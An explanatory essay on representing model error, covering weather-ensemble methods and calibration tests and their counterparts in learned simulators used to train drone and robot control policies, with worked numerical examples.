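Model error also affects the estimate of the current weather from which every forecast starts. Weather centres produce this estimate by data assimilation, which corrects a forecast from a few hours earlier with new observations. For a single quantity, the calculation is

new estimate = forecast + w(observation − forecast), with w = P/(P + R).

R is the variance of the observation error. P is the variance of the forecast error, which many systems estimate from an ensemble. If the ensemble's spread is too small, P is too small and the system gives the observations too little weight.

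Suppose the forecast wind is 10, an instrument measures 16, and the variance of the instrument's error, R, is 4. If the ensemble's variance is 1, the measurement gets a weight of 0.2 and the new estimate is 11.2. If the variance of the forecast's error is really 9, the weight should be 0.69 and the estimate 14.2. The next forecast then starts from a less accurate estimate than it could have. Over many such cycles, the ensemble's spread can shrink so far that new observations have almost no effect and the estimate drifts away from the real weather.

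Covariance inflation counters this by moving every run further from the ensemble mean before the correction. In the example, tripling the distances raises the variance from 1 to 9. Engineers usually tune the inflation factor by comparing forecasts with later observations. Where few observations narrow the ensemble again, repeated inflation can make the spread far too large.

Multiplication also represents error only in directions in which the runs already differ. If every run has the same wrong wind direction, the differences are zero, and multiplying them leaves them at zero. Some centres therefore add random patterns to the runs, for instance from past forecast errors. This creates differences where there were none, although an error pattern from last winter may not suit today's weather.

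### Errors that last

How long a random error persists can matter as much as its size. Suppose a simulated drone drifts with the wind for 100 seconds, and the simulated wind is wrong by about 1 metre per second. If the error is independent from one second to the next, most of it cancels, and the drone ends up about 10 metres off. If the same error lasts the whole time, the drone is 100 metres off. In between are errors that fade gradually, such as

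e(t) = ρ e(t−1) + √(1 − ρ²) σ z(t),

where z(t) is fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With ρ = 0.95 and σ = 1 metre per second, the drone is typically 56 metres off, although at any one moment the error is no larger than in the first case.

*Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus, 2026) studied this in the Lorenz '96 system, a simplified imitation of the atmosphere that is small enough for the truth to be known exactly. In this experiment, the system had eight slow variables in a ring, each coupled to 32 fast ones. The full system served as reality. The forecast model contained only the slow variables and approximated the influence of the fast ones with a formula, as a weather model does for clouds.

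From each of 300 true states, the team made 20 slightly different starting states and ran the model 20 times from each, with different random numbers in the formula. Averaging the 20 runs from one starting state removes most of the model's randomness, so the differences between these averages show the effect of the starting states. Averaging across starting states isolates the effect of the model's randomness in the same way. The variance that remains is the interaction between them, which arises because a random disturbance grows more from some states than from others:

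total variance = starting state + model randomness + interaction.

When the formula contained no randomness, the spread was clearly too small. Bayesian estimation of the formula's coefficients did not fix this, because the long training record determined them so precisely that runs with different plausible values were almost identical at first. The formula was still wrong, because the same state of the slow variables can occur with many states of the fast ones.

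The spread of the forecasts matched their actual error most closely when the model's random noise persisted from step to step. Differences in starting conditions were the main source of early spread unless the noise was persistent, but the interaction between those differences and the noise soon became the largest component. More elaborate neural networks predicted the slow variables slightly better, but they also needed persistent noise to produce a realistic spread. At longer lead times, a simple cubic formula with persistent noise matched spread to error slightly better than the best network did.

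None of these methods changed the ensemble's eventual spread, because runs of a chaotic system end up as different from each other as any two randomly chosen states. The noise only affects how quickly they get there. Every ensemble's spread also fell further below its error as the lead time grew from one time unit to two, or roughly from five days to ten. Lorenz '96 has unusually simple statistics, which favours simple formulas, so the comparison with neural networks may not carry over to real weather. The importance of persistence fits ECMWF's use of random patterns that last for days.

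### Ensembles from neural networks

The first learned weather models were poorly suited to ensembles. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson (2025) attribute this to training that minimised mean squared error. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error has a weak storm in both places. Runs of such a model from different starting states are therefore too smooth and too similar to each other.

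GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, avoids this by using diffusion. Its network learns to remove noise added to records of real weather. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, guided by the preceding weather, until a plausible state 12 hours ahead remains. Different initial noise leads to a different state. Diffusion is slow because the network has to run many times for each 12-hour step.

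ECMWF's learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, needs only one run of the network per step. The network takes random numbers as input along with the weather. In training, it makes two forecasts from the same start with different random numbers. The training score, the continuous ranked probability score, improves when both forecasts are close to the real weather and worsens when they are too alike. Version 1 was up to 25% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on some measures, but worse for wind 10 metres above the ground, the wind that matters most to the drone company.

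Version 1 also had too much spread for several quantities higher in the atmosphere. Lang and Magnusson think this is likely because it took the differences between its starting conditions from the physics-based ensemble, which has larger errors. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, version 2 replaced version 1 on 12 May 2026 and makes 51 forecasts four times a day, each covering 15 days. The physics-based ensemble still runs alongside it.

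A network trained with random inputs learns to reproduce the variety of weather that followed similar conditions in the past, but those inputs do not represent the possibility that the network has learned something wrong. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind system that adds a separate method for this. The developers train several networks independently, and a random vector slightly alters a network's internal calculations on each run. Training scores each location separately, but the forecasts still have realistic patterns across the map. A drone needs those patterns to be realistic because a single stretch of bad weather is enough to make a route dangerous.

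WeatherNext 2 used four such networks. According to Google, it makes 64 forecasts and is eight times faster than its diffusion-based counterpart. Google DeepMind's current system, WeatherNext 3, came out on 3 September 2026 and produces a new 64-run ensemble every hour. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *WeatherNext 3* that the system has only two networks and compensates with "epistemic dropout".

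Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units. In each training step, WeatherNext 3 switches off the same units in all the runs it compares, so the network has to produce the right spread from its random vector rather than from dropout. When it makes real forecasts, it switches off different units in each run, which adds spread. This helps because a network usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new weather, so the spread it learns in training is too small.

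In a six-week comparison in July and August 2026, WeatherNext 3 scored about 10% better than AIFS ENS v2 on conditions above the surface in the first week of the forecast. But its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and size generally had less spread, relative to their errors, than WeatherNext 2's. Rasp and colleagues suggest that WeatherNext 3's larger network may have fitted the cyclone records too closely.

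Networks trained on the same records also share the errors in those records, and a change in their input can affect them all at once. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that AIFS v1's errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20% when ECMWF tested it with starting states from cycle 50r1. Version 1 had trained only on earlier starting states. ECMWF fixed most of the problem by training version 2 partly on the new data.

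### Separating observation error from model error

A forecaster who knew how much uncertainty came from the observations and how much from the model would know whether to invest in better instruments or a better model. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two sources in Aardvark Weather, a learned model that makes forecasts directly from raw observations. Its encoder network turns the observations into a map of the current weather, and its processor network moves that map forward one day at a time.

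The team added learned noise to the encoder and dropout to the processor. They drew seven versions of the starting map and ran seven forecasts from each. Differences between the averages of the seven groups measure the encoder's contribution to the variance, and differences within the groups measure the processor's. The encoder accounted for 13% of the variance one day ahead and 4% ten days ahead, and the processor accounted for the rest.

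As a check, the team withheld the data from IASI, the most influential satellite instrument. The encoder's variance rose by 66 to 84% over the first four days, while the processor's variance changed by at most about 10%. This is good evidence that the encoder's noise responds to missing observations, but it does not show that 13% is the right share.

The encoder's share seems too low. At the start of the forecast, before the processor adds anything, the spread was only 60% of the actual error. By the next day the total spread was about right, which suggests that the processor's dropout was making up for spread the encoder failed to supply. When the team trained the processor on starting maps without noise, the encoder's share at day one rose to 25%. Almeida and colleagues therefore treat the encoder's share as a lower limit for the effect of the observations, and the processor's share as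 an upper limit for the effect of the model.

The calculation also counts the interaction between the two sources in the processor's share. In Lorenz '96, that interaction soon became the largest component of the spread. The 96% figure at day ten therefore does not mean that a perfect model would remove nearly all the uncertainty, because errors in the starting map would still grow.

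## Building model error into a learned simulator

A company preparing a simulator for policy training can borrow most of the forecasters' methods. It can train the policy in many slightly different simulators, so that behaviour that relies on a mistake in one gets less reward in the others. This works better when the simulators differ from each other in ways similar to how they differ from reality.

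### Several networks trained on the same data

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) proposed a learned simulator made of several neural networks. Each network trains on its own random resample of the recorded data and predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The predicted variances represent randomness in the next state, and the differences between the networks' predictions represent model uncertainty.

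*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026) uses this disagreement to decide where to trust the simulator. Rollouts stop when they reach a state where the networks disagree by more than a threshold. The simulation lemma explains why this helps. Its bound depends on the simulator's largest error anywhere, but if rollouts never leave a region, only the largest error inside that region counts. The policy can then plan further ahead than the simulator's worst error would allow.

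Small errors still build up inside the region. The usual way to simulate a rollout is to pick one of the networks at random for each step, which mixes their disagreement into the simulated randomness. If two networks predict that a drone will drift 9 and 11 metres, each with a variance of 3, the random draws have a variance of 4, of which 1 comes from the disagreement.

A method called Infoprop removes it. With v for the variance due to chance and d for the variance due to disagreement, Infoprop shrinks each draw's distance from the mean by the factor

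K = v/(v + d),

which is 3/4 here, so a draw of 14 metres becomes 13. It then adds noise with variance (1 − K)v = 0.75, and the simulated positions end up with a variance of 3, as chance alone would produce. The added noise also serves as a measure of how much information about the real system each step loses. The rollout stops when the total loss passes a second threshold. These thresholds matter a great deal, because within them the policy trains as if the networks' combined prediction were correct.

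With this method, a small unicycle robot, which has to balance while driving, learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving. The learned policy clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a model of the robot.

### Errors that the networks share

Disagreement is a good guide to error only if the networks can represent the real system and are right on average where they have enough data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, examine what happens otherwise. The expected squared error of a prediction is

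chance + bias² + variance.

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble can reveal their variance, which is how much they differ from one another, but not their bias, which is the error of their average prediction. A network that predicts its own noise level learns it from its errors, so its noise estimate includes the bias.

They demonstrated this with a curve that oscillates rapidly on one side, where the data contain almost no noise. The networks all learned too smooth a curve there. Their predictions agreed, and their noise estimates included the error from the poor fit. An engineer reading those numbers would wrongly conclude that better training could not help.

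Disagreement may also miss part of the variance, because networks trained on the same data differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that these random differences mattered more than which data happened to be collected, which helps explain why ensembles often work well. That finding covers only variance, so a bias shared by all the networks can still go undetected. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), networks that process graph data kept agreeing on unfamiliar inputs even as their errors grew.

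If the networks' errors have a correlation of 0.95, their spread understates the error of their mean by more than a factor of four, however many networks there are. This follows from the formula for combining weather models.

Suppose the drone company's logs come only from good seasons. Every network learns a loss rate of 2%, and more logs of the same kind make their predictions more similar. If the networks receive wind speed as an input, a gust stronger than any in the logs may make them disagree, which is a useful warning. But if a faulty batch of rotors causes a bad season, none of their inputs will look unusual.

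### Randomizing physical parameters

Engineers who start from a hand-written physics simulator often trust its equations more than the numbers in them. In domain randomization, they draw the uncertain numbers, such as masses and friction, from chosen ranges and train the policy to maximize

average over μ of J(π; μ),

where J(π; μ) is the return of policy π in a simulator with parameters μ.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They randomized 95 parameters over wide ranges. For example, the mass of each part of the arm varied from a quarter to four times its normal value. A simple network trained without randomization failed all 10 trials on the real arm. With randomization, the same type of network succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and a network with memory succeeded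 in 89% of 28. Memory helps because the policy can estimate how slippery the puck is from its movement so far.

The choice of which parameters to randomize made a large difference. When the team stopped varying the time between actions, which stands in for controller delays, success on the real arm fell to 29%. Without simulated sensor noise it fell to 25%, whereas fixing the masses reduced it only to 64%. Each figure comes from 12 to 22 trials, so only the large differences mean much. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), which describes a simulator for small drones, similarly recommends always randomizing motor lag and delay, because these are usually the largest effects that such simulators leave out.

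*Physical AI* (2026) recommends redrawing each parameter on the timescale at which it really varies. If the drone company draws a new loss rate for every simulated flight, using its one-in-five estimate, losses average a steady 4% and the policy learns to take the sheltered route every time. If the company draws one rate for a whole simulated season and gives the policy memory, the policy can learn to infer the kind of season from early losses.

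The choice of ranges alone can determine the policy's behaviour. If the loss rate is drawn evenly from 1% to 3%, it averages 2%, and a policy without memory takes the short route. If the range is zero to 12%, the average is 6%, the short route is worth only 3.4, and such a policy always avoids it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore advises engineers to measure what they can first and randomize only what remains uncertain. According to *Physical AI*, ranges that are too broad make policies cautious without fixing the failures that occur in real use.

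### Errors outside the simulator's equations

Domain randomization, like ECMWF's SPP scheme, varies the parameters in a formula whose form may be wrong. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing a parameter has the same effect on a simulated robot as adding torque at its joints. Domain randomization therefore amounts to adding random torques, but only those that the simulator's equations can produce. If a real joint flexes like a spring and the simulator has only rigid joints, no choice of mass or friction will reproduce the effect.

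One method adds extra torques to simulated robots, using small neural networks with random weights to generate them. Each training episode uses a new network, and the torque depends on the robot's position and movement. The networks are not trained or fitted to real data, because their purpose is to expose the policy to a wide variety of errors. Half of the simulated robots receive no extra torque, so that the policy also learns to walk normally.

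The team tested the policies in a second simulator with springs added to the joints, which none of the policies had encountered in training. The target walking speed was 0.8 metres per second. Policies trained with random networks averaged 0.36 metres per second, those trained with simpler random forces averaged 0.06, and those trained with domain randomization made no forward progress. The domain randomization policies may have been a weak baseline, since they averaged only 0.42 even without the springs.

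On a real humanoid robot, all three methods did about equally well on a laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick, every policy trained with domain randomization fell, and every policy trained with random networks stayed upright.

This method assumes that the real error is a fairly smooth force below a chosen limit, here 50 newton-metres at each joint. For a drone, the random networks could imitate wind that changes around a building, but they would poorly imitate a rotor that suddenly breaks.

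### Adding an explicit error term

Random errors prepare a policy for many possible faults, but they do not use what the company has recorded about the actual one. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) treated the simulator's error as an unknown function that they could estimate from data. They wrote each observation z at setting x as

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here η is the simulator, θ is its parameters and ε is measurement noise. The discrepancy function δ is the error that remains even with the best parameters. They represented δ by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs.

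An example shows what happens when engineers leave δ out. O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, presents it from work with Brynjarsdóttir. A machine turns effort x into work, and the simulator assumes that work is βx. The true efficiency β is 0.65, but friction reduces the actual output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Fitting the simulator to measurements with x between 0.1 and 4 gives:

| Measurements | Estimate of β | Standard deviation |
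|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 |

The true value is 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than 6 with 91, so more data make the engineer more certain of a wrong answer. At x = 6, outside the measured range, the simulator fitted to 91 measurements predicts an output of 3.43, while the real output is 3.00.

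Adding δ makes the uncertainty about β much wider and stops it from shrinking misleadingly as data accumulate, though the estimate in the example still missed 0.65. β is hard to estimate because the data determine only the sum of the simulator and the discrepancy δ, and for any value of β, some function δ makes that sum fit perfectly. Predictions within the range of the data are good and improve with more data, but additional measurements between 0 and 4 do not improve the prediction at x = 6. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) also finds the method unreliable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting the real system.

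O'Hagan's remedy is to build in what engineers know about the error. Friction has no effect at zero effort and reduces the output more as effort grows, so the error term δ should start at zero and become increasingly negative. Predicting beyond the range of the data requires knowing how the error behaves there too, and that knowledge is harder to obtain.

The drone company could use a discrepancy function to correct its simulator's battery consumption. If the logs contain winds up to 10 metres per second, the correction should work well at 8. In a gust of 16, a standard Gaussian process returns to an average correction of zero, with wide uncertainty. A policy that used the average correction alone would then train in the uncorrected simulator for the most dangerous conditions.

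Roboticists use the same idea and call it residual modeling. Kaufmann, Scaramuzza and colleagues used it for Swift, an autonomous drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions in June 2022. They flew a first policy on the real track and fitted models to the errors in the simulated motion and in the drone's estimate of its own position. They then continued training the policy in a simulator with those errors added. Racing suits this method because the drone flies the same short course repeatedly and rarely leaves the range of its data.

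Cha and colleagues point out that such corrections often need a lot of real data. They may also need sensors the robot lacks, or a policy that already works well enough to collect the data.

### Sets of probability distributions

All these methods rely on a probability distribution over networks, parameters or error functions. A designer who cannot justify a particular distribution can use a set of them, known as imprecise probabilities, and judge each action by its worst case, as in robust reinforcement learning. If the company knows only that the loss rate is between 1% and 3.5%, the short route is worth at least 10 − 110 × 0.035 = 6.15, which is still more than the sheltered route is worth.

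Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesian models in 2020 to let an agent learn with such sets. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. One such hypothesis is that the loss rate never exceeds 3.5%, whatever pattern the losses follow. This is true if the rate is 1% in the morning and 3% in the afternoon, whereas any model with a constant rate would be wrong. This offers a way to deal with misspecification, because the agent does not need a hypothesis that describes reality completely.

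The agent gives prior weights to several such hypotheses and revises them as it observes more. The theory is meant to guarantee that if one of the hypotheses is true, the agent will eventually earn about as much as the best policy would in the worst case that hypothesis allows. A less specific hypothesis gives a weaker guarantee. For example, if the limit is 12% instead of 3.5%, the guaranteed value of the short route falls to −3.2.

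Updating a set is also more complicated than updating a single distribution. An agent that updates each member separately may abandon a plan that was the best at the start. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by also tracking the reward the plan would have received if events had gone differently. The work has mostly produced theorems about learning, and a drone company could not yet use it as a standard training method.

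### Predicting false rollouts

Generative world models produce video of what would follow from an action. Their rollouts can look convincing while departing from what would really happen, which researchers call hallucination. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and identified three types:

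- The model misreads the scene at the start, for example by giving an unfamiliar maze the walls of one it has seen before.
- It ignores the action and shows a plausible future that would look much the same whatever the agent did.
- It drifts into impossible events during a long rollout, such as a ball reappearing in play after a point in the game Pong.

Three warning scores can be computed without extra training. The first measures how much a predicted state changes when it is converted into an image and back. The other two use the fact that the model generates each prediction by removing noise in several steps. The second score measures how much the prediction shifts between steps, and the third measures how much it varies with different initial noise. Each score is divided by the amount of movement in the scene, because fast scenes raise all three.

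On about 9,000 test sequences, each score had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the actual error. Tasks on which the model failed also scored higher than tasks on which it succeeded in 87 to 94% of pairs, depending on the score and the type of failure. For rollouts that drifted, however, the amount of movement alone achieved 93%, so the new scores added little there.

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination comes mainly from gaps in the training data. Sampling every task equally often, instead of every frame, improved all three scores and the rollouts. But the number of recorded frames per task predicted failure barely better than chance, so variety within a task probably matters more than quantity.

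They also used the first score to collect new data. The model simulated several courses of action, and the agent carried out the one with the highest predicted hallucination. This resembles Dann and colleagues' search for the places where a simulator is worst. After retraining on 50 recordings collected this way for each of 10 new tasks, planning with the model scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.276 before retraining. Retraining on random actions instead lowered the score to 0.228, while retraining on recordings of experts or human players raised it to 0.362. Each score comes from only three attempts per task.

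Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, use predicted hallucination while training the policy. They generated video from recorded robot actions, compared it with the real recordings, and trained a separate network to predict the mismatch H on a scale from 0 to 1. During policy training, they reduce the reward R for each short piece of video to

(1 − αH)R.

With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, the policy loses 15% of the reward. This penalty discourages the policy from exploiting false successes, but it does nothing about false failures, where the reward is already close to zero.

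Human reviewers labelled 50 video clips, and the network scored the hallucinated clip higher than the one without hallucinations in 94% of pairs. A standard measure of image quality ranked only 31% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture is not evidence that the prediction is right.

The effect on the policies was smaller. The discount raised average success across three groups of simulated tasks from 60.9% to 63.7%. Success rose by 8 percentage points in one group and 2.6 in another, but fell by 2.4 in the third. Raising α to 1 turned that loss into a gain of 2.2 points, but a team would need real test results to choose the setting. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for the best alternative, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

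### Counterparts in weather forecasting

Each of these methods has a close relative among the forecasters' methods, and each pair shares an assumption:

| For training a policy | In weather forecasting | Shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Several networks trained on the same data | Several independently trained weather networks | The networks make different mistakes |
| Domain randomization | SPP | The equations have the right form |
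| Random forces | SPPT | The random changes resemble the real errors |
| Discrepancy function or residual model | Correcting the average error found in hindcasts | New situations resemble the recorded ones |
| Set of distributions | Models from several centres, without weights | The set is wide enough to include the truth |
| Hallucination score | Spread that changes from day to day | The warning signs of error stay the same |

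The comparison with weather forecasting fails because training a policy favours behaviour whose performance the simulator overestimates. A forecast model's errors have no such effect on the weather, so a storm does not become more likely because the model underestimates it.

As a simple example of this effect, suppose that 100 policies all have a true value of 6, and that the simulator's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. An ensemble with a spread of 1 gives the right uncertainty for a policy picked at random. But the highest of the 100 estimates will be about 8.5 on average, which is too high by 2.5 times the ensemble's spread. The company therefore has to check its uncertainty estimates on flights by the policy it has trained, as well as on the flights in its old logs.

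## Checking that the stated uncertainty matches the real errors

The uncertainty estimates from an ensemble or a learned simulator can look reasonable and still be wrong. Checking them requires comparing many past uncertainty estimates with what happened. Weather forecasters have standard tests for this, and most of them also work for simulators.

### Calibration and sharpness

*Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) defines an ensemble as calibrated when its members are statistically indistinguishable from the truth. For forecasts of individual events, calibration means that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distributions are, whether or not they are right.

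A constant forecast of a 4% loss rate for every short-route flight is calibrated over many seasons, because 4% is the long-run average. A forecaster who could recognise the bad seasons would forecast 2% in good seasons and 12% in bad ones. Those forecasts are also calibrated, but sharper. With the constant 4% forecast, the company always takes the sheltered route and earns 6 per flight. The sharper forecasts let it take the short route in good seasons, which raises its average earnings per flight to 0.8 × 7.8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.44.

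### The spread–skill ratio

For an ensemble of M members, the spread–skill ratio is

√[(M + 1)/M × mean ensemble variance] / (root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean).

The factor (M + 1)/M allows for the extra error that comes from averaging only a few members. Without it, even a perfect small ensemble would look overconfident.

Suppose that ten-member gust forecasts have a mean variance of 4 over many days, and that the error of their mean is 3 metres per second. The ratio is √(1.1 × 4)/3 ≈ 0.70. To bring it to 1, the company has to multiply each member's distance from the ensemble mean by 1/0.70 ≈ 1.43.

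If the mean forecast is 11 metres per second and the drone's limit is still 16, this correction raises the estimated loss probability from 0.9% to 4.8%, assuming normally distributed errors. The value of the short route falls from 9.1 to 4.7, which is lower than the value of the sheltered route.

Widening the spread is the wrong remedy if the error comes from a constant bias. In the example, an ensemble with the right spread would also have a ratio of 0.70 if its mean forecast were always 2.1 metres per second too low. The company should therefore subtract any average error before calculating the ratio.

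### Rank histograms

A rank histogram shows where the truth falls among the sorted ensemble members. Ten members leave eleven positions, which are equally likely if the ensemble is calibrated, so a calibrated ensemble gives a flat histogram. If the ensemble is too narrow, the truth falls outside all the members too often and the histogram is U-shaped. If it is too wide, the truth falls in the middle positions too often. A sloped histogram indicates bias, which the spread–skill ratio cannot distinguish from a lack of spread. In the gust example without bias, the truth would fall outside all ten members about 33% of the time, compared with 18% for a calibrated ensemble.

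A flat histogram does not show that a forecast is useful. The company could draw ten gust values at random from past years and call them today's forecast. The histogram would be flat as long as the climate stayed the same, but the forecast would contain no information about today.

### Scores for the whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards calibration and sharpness together. For members x₁ to x_M and an observed value y, the version that corrects for ensemble size is

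CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xₘ − y| − [1/(2M(M − 1))] Σ |xₘ − xₖ|,

where the second sum covers every ordered pair of members. The first term is the average distance from the members to the truth, and the second is half the average distance between two members. Lower scores are better. If three members predict gusts of 8, 10 and 14 and the real gust is 13, the score is 3 − 2 = 1. A narrower ensemble with the same mean (10, 10.5 and 11.5) scores 1.83. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by giving the true distribution.

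The CRPS is a single number, so it does not show whether a poor score comes from an inaccurate mean or the wrong spread. When forecasters average it over a map, it also ignores how errors at different places are related. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) points out that a physically impossible ensemble can get the best score when each point is scored separately.

When McGibbon and colleagues trained a weather network on this score alone, its forecasts were too noisy at small scales, and its spread–skill ratio fell to between 0.75 and 0.89 by day 15. Adding a second training term, which compared patterns at every scale, removed most of the noise and brought the spread close to the error.

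For a yes-or-no event, such as a gust above 16, forecasters use the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The constant 4% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.0384, and the forecasts of 2% and 12% have 0.0368. This improvement of about 4% raises the company's earnings by 24%, so a score can rank forecasts, but it doesn't measure their value to a particular user.

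### Right on average but wrong from day to day

An ensemble's spread can be right on average and still be wrong on most days. Suppose the gust forecast has a mean of 10 and a spread of 3 every day. The real error has a standard deviation of 1 on half the days, when the weather is settled, and 4.1 on the other half. The mean squared error is 9, so the spread–skill ratio is 1.

The stated loss probability is 2.3% every day, which makes the short route look worth 7.5. On unsettled days the true probability is 7.3% and the route is worth 2.0, so the company loses 4 per flight by taking it instead of the sheltered one. Multiplying every spread by the same number cannot fix this.

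To test for this problem, forecasters group cases by the stated spread and measure the error in each group. Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026) did this for eight ensembles in *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*. In ten-day forecasts from ensembles trained to be probabilistic, the error was 9 to 14 times as large in the tenth of cases with the most spread as in the tenth with the least. The spread therefore indicated which cases were uncertain.

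They also tested four ensembles that needed less compute, made by randomly altering the weights of networks trained to give a single forecast. One day ahead, the errors of these ensembles were 2.2 to 3.5 times as large as their spreads, but the errors still rose with the spread. This fault is the easier one to correct, because the spread already indicates which forecasts are more uncertain and only needs to be larger.

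### Results for learned weather ensembles

Recent learned ensembles do well on the standard tests. Bonev and colleagues found that a 50-member ensemble from NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 had spread–skill ratios approaching 1. Its spread was slightly too large in the first 24 hours, then too small, then gradually became about right.

*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, November 2026) reported an average ratio of 0.99 over the first ten days, in both 2020 and 2022. The system pools three small networks, uses dropout to produce variety, and took 2.7 days to train on one older graphics processor. For five quantities above the surface, its ratio differed from 1 by an average of 0.007, the smallest difference of any ensemble in the comparison.

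Sonny-ENS was well calibrated but less accurate than FGN, the Google DeepMind system that uses independently trained networks, which had a 6.3% lower CRPS in 2022. The comparison favoured Sonny-ENS because it started from a reconstruction of past weather that also served as the truth, while FGN started from the analyses available to forecasters at the time. Cheon also tested forecasts of rarer events, temperatures among the highest 5% for the month. Their Brier score was better than that of always forecasting a 5% chance, by 70% one day ahead and 24% at ten days.

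The calibration of ACE2.5-ERA5, which McGibbon and colleagues built for both weather and climate, depended on the timescale. From day 3 of a weather forecast, its spread matched its error to within 4%. But in simulations of 1940 to 2025, the observed global temperature for a year was often far outside the range of the runs. The model varied too little from year to year, which its good short-range results did not reveal.

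### Calibrated everywhere except in the average

Averages over an area can be just as misleading. In the altered-weight ensembles of Adamov and colleagues, each member multiplies a network's weights by slightly different random factors and keeps the same factors for the whole forecast. At ten days, the spread–skill ratios were:

| Network | At individual grid points | For the global average |
|---|---|---|
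| GraphCast | 1.08 | 3.2 |
| AIFS | 1.11 | 2.5 |
| Aurora | 0.94 | 1.6 |
| SFNO | 0.97 | 0.66 |

All four would have passed a check that looked only at individual grid points. But three had far too much spread in the global average, because altered weights push a member's whole map in the same direction at every step.

An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a forecast covers 100 regions, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 3. The error of the 100-region average then has a standard deviation of 0.3. Now suppose each ensemble member has a shared offset with a standard deviation of 1, plus independent local differences with a standard deviation of 2.8. The spread in each region is 3, which is right, but the spread of the average is 1.04, more than three times too large.

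The repairs only partly worked. Adding differences in the starting weather reduced GraphCast's ratio from 3.2 to 1.9. Redrawing the random factors during the forecast barely helped Aurora or AIFS. SFNO avoided the excess because its noise affected only the largest weather patterns. Ensembles trained to be probabilistic did better, but their ratios for the global average still ranged from 0.62 to 1.42.

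The company should therefore test the quantity its decision depends on. Suppose the short route has ten stretches, each with a calibrated 1% chance of a destructive gust. If the gusts always occur together, the chance of losing the drone is 1% and the short route is worth 8.9. If they are independent, the chance of losing it rises to 9.6% and the route is worth −0.5. Checking each stretch separately cannot distinguish these cases. The company should instead compare the strongest gust along the whole route in each ensemble member with the strongest gust that occurred.

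### When simulators agree on the wrong future

Learned simulators need a further check because their errors accumulate over a rollout. Those that work from camera images usually compress each image into a latent state, a short list of numbers, and predict how that state will change. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement among several networks reveals the error in such rollouts. They studied two versions of the recurrent state-space model, the type of simulator in the widely used Dreamer agents.

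The tests used four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a cheetah run, making a one-legged robot hop, and making a two-legged robot run. For each task, the team trained five simulators from different random starts. They added an ensemble of five networks to each simulator to predict the next latent state, and measured uncertainty by how much those networks disagreed.

For each trained simulator, the team selected the ten starting states with the least disagreement and the ten with the most, then ran ten 50-step rollouts from each state. An additional network translated the latent states into body positions. They then took the same actions in the real environment (here a physics simulator) and measured how far the predicted positions were from the actual ones.

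The error grew over the rollout from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but the ensemble's disagreement did not grow with it. The disagreement stayed low when the starting state was familiar. When it was unfamiliar, the disagreement began high but soon fell to the same low level, because the members' predictions converged even though they were wrong.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the simulator pulls unusual states back towards states common in training. A simulated drone tipped over by a gust might gradually return to normal flight while the real one crashed. All five networks were trained on plenty of normal flight, so their predictions would then agree, and a rule that stops rollouts when the networks disagree would miss the error.

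The simulators also overestimated rewards. For each trained simulator, the team compared predicted and actual rewards over 50 steps from 1,000 random starting states. Predictions were accurate when the simulator received a new observation at every step, but rollouts without observations systematically predicted too much reward, likely because the common situations in the training data come from a policy that already performs well. This bias matters because Dreamer's policies learn from rollouts without observations.

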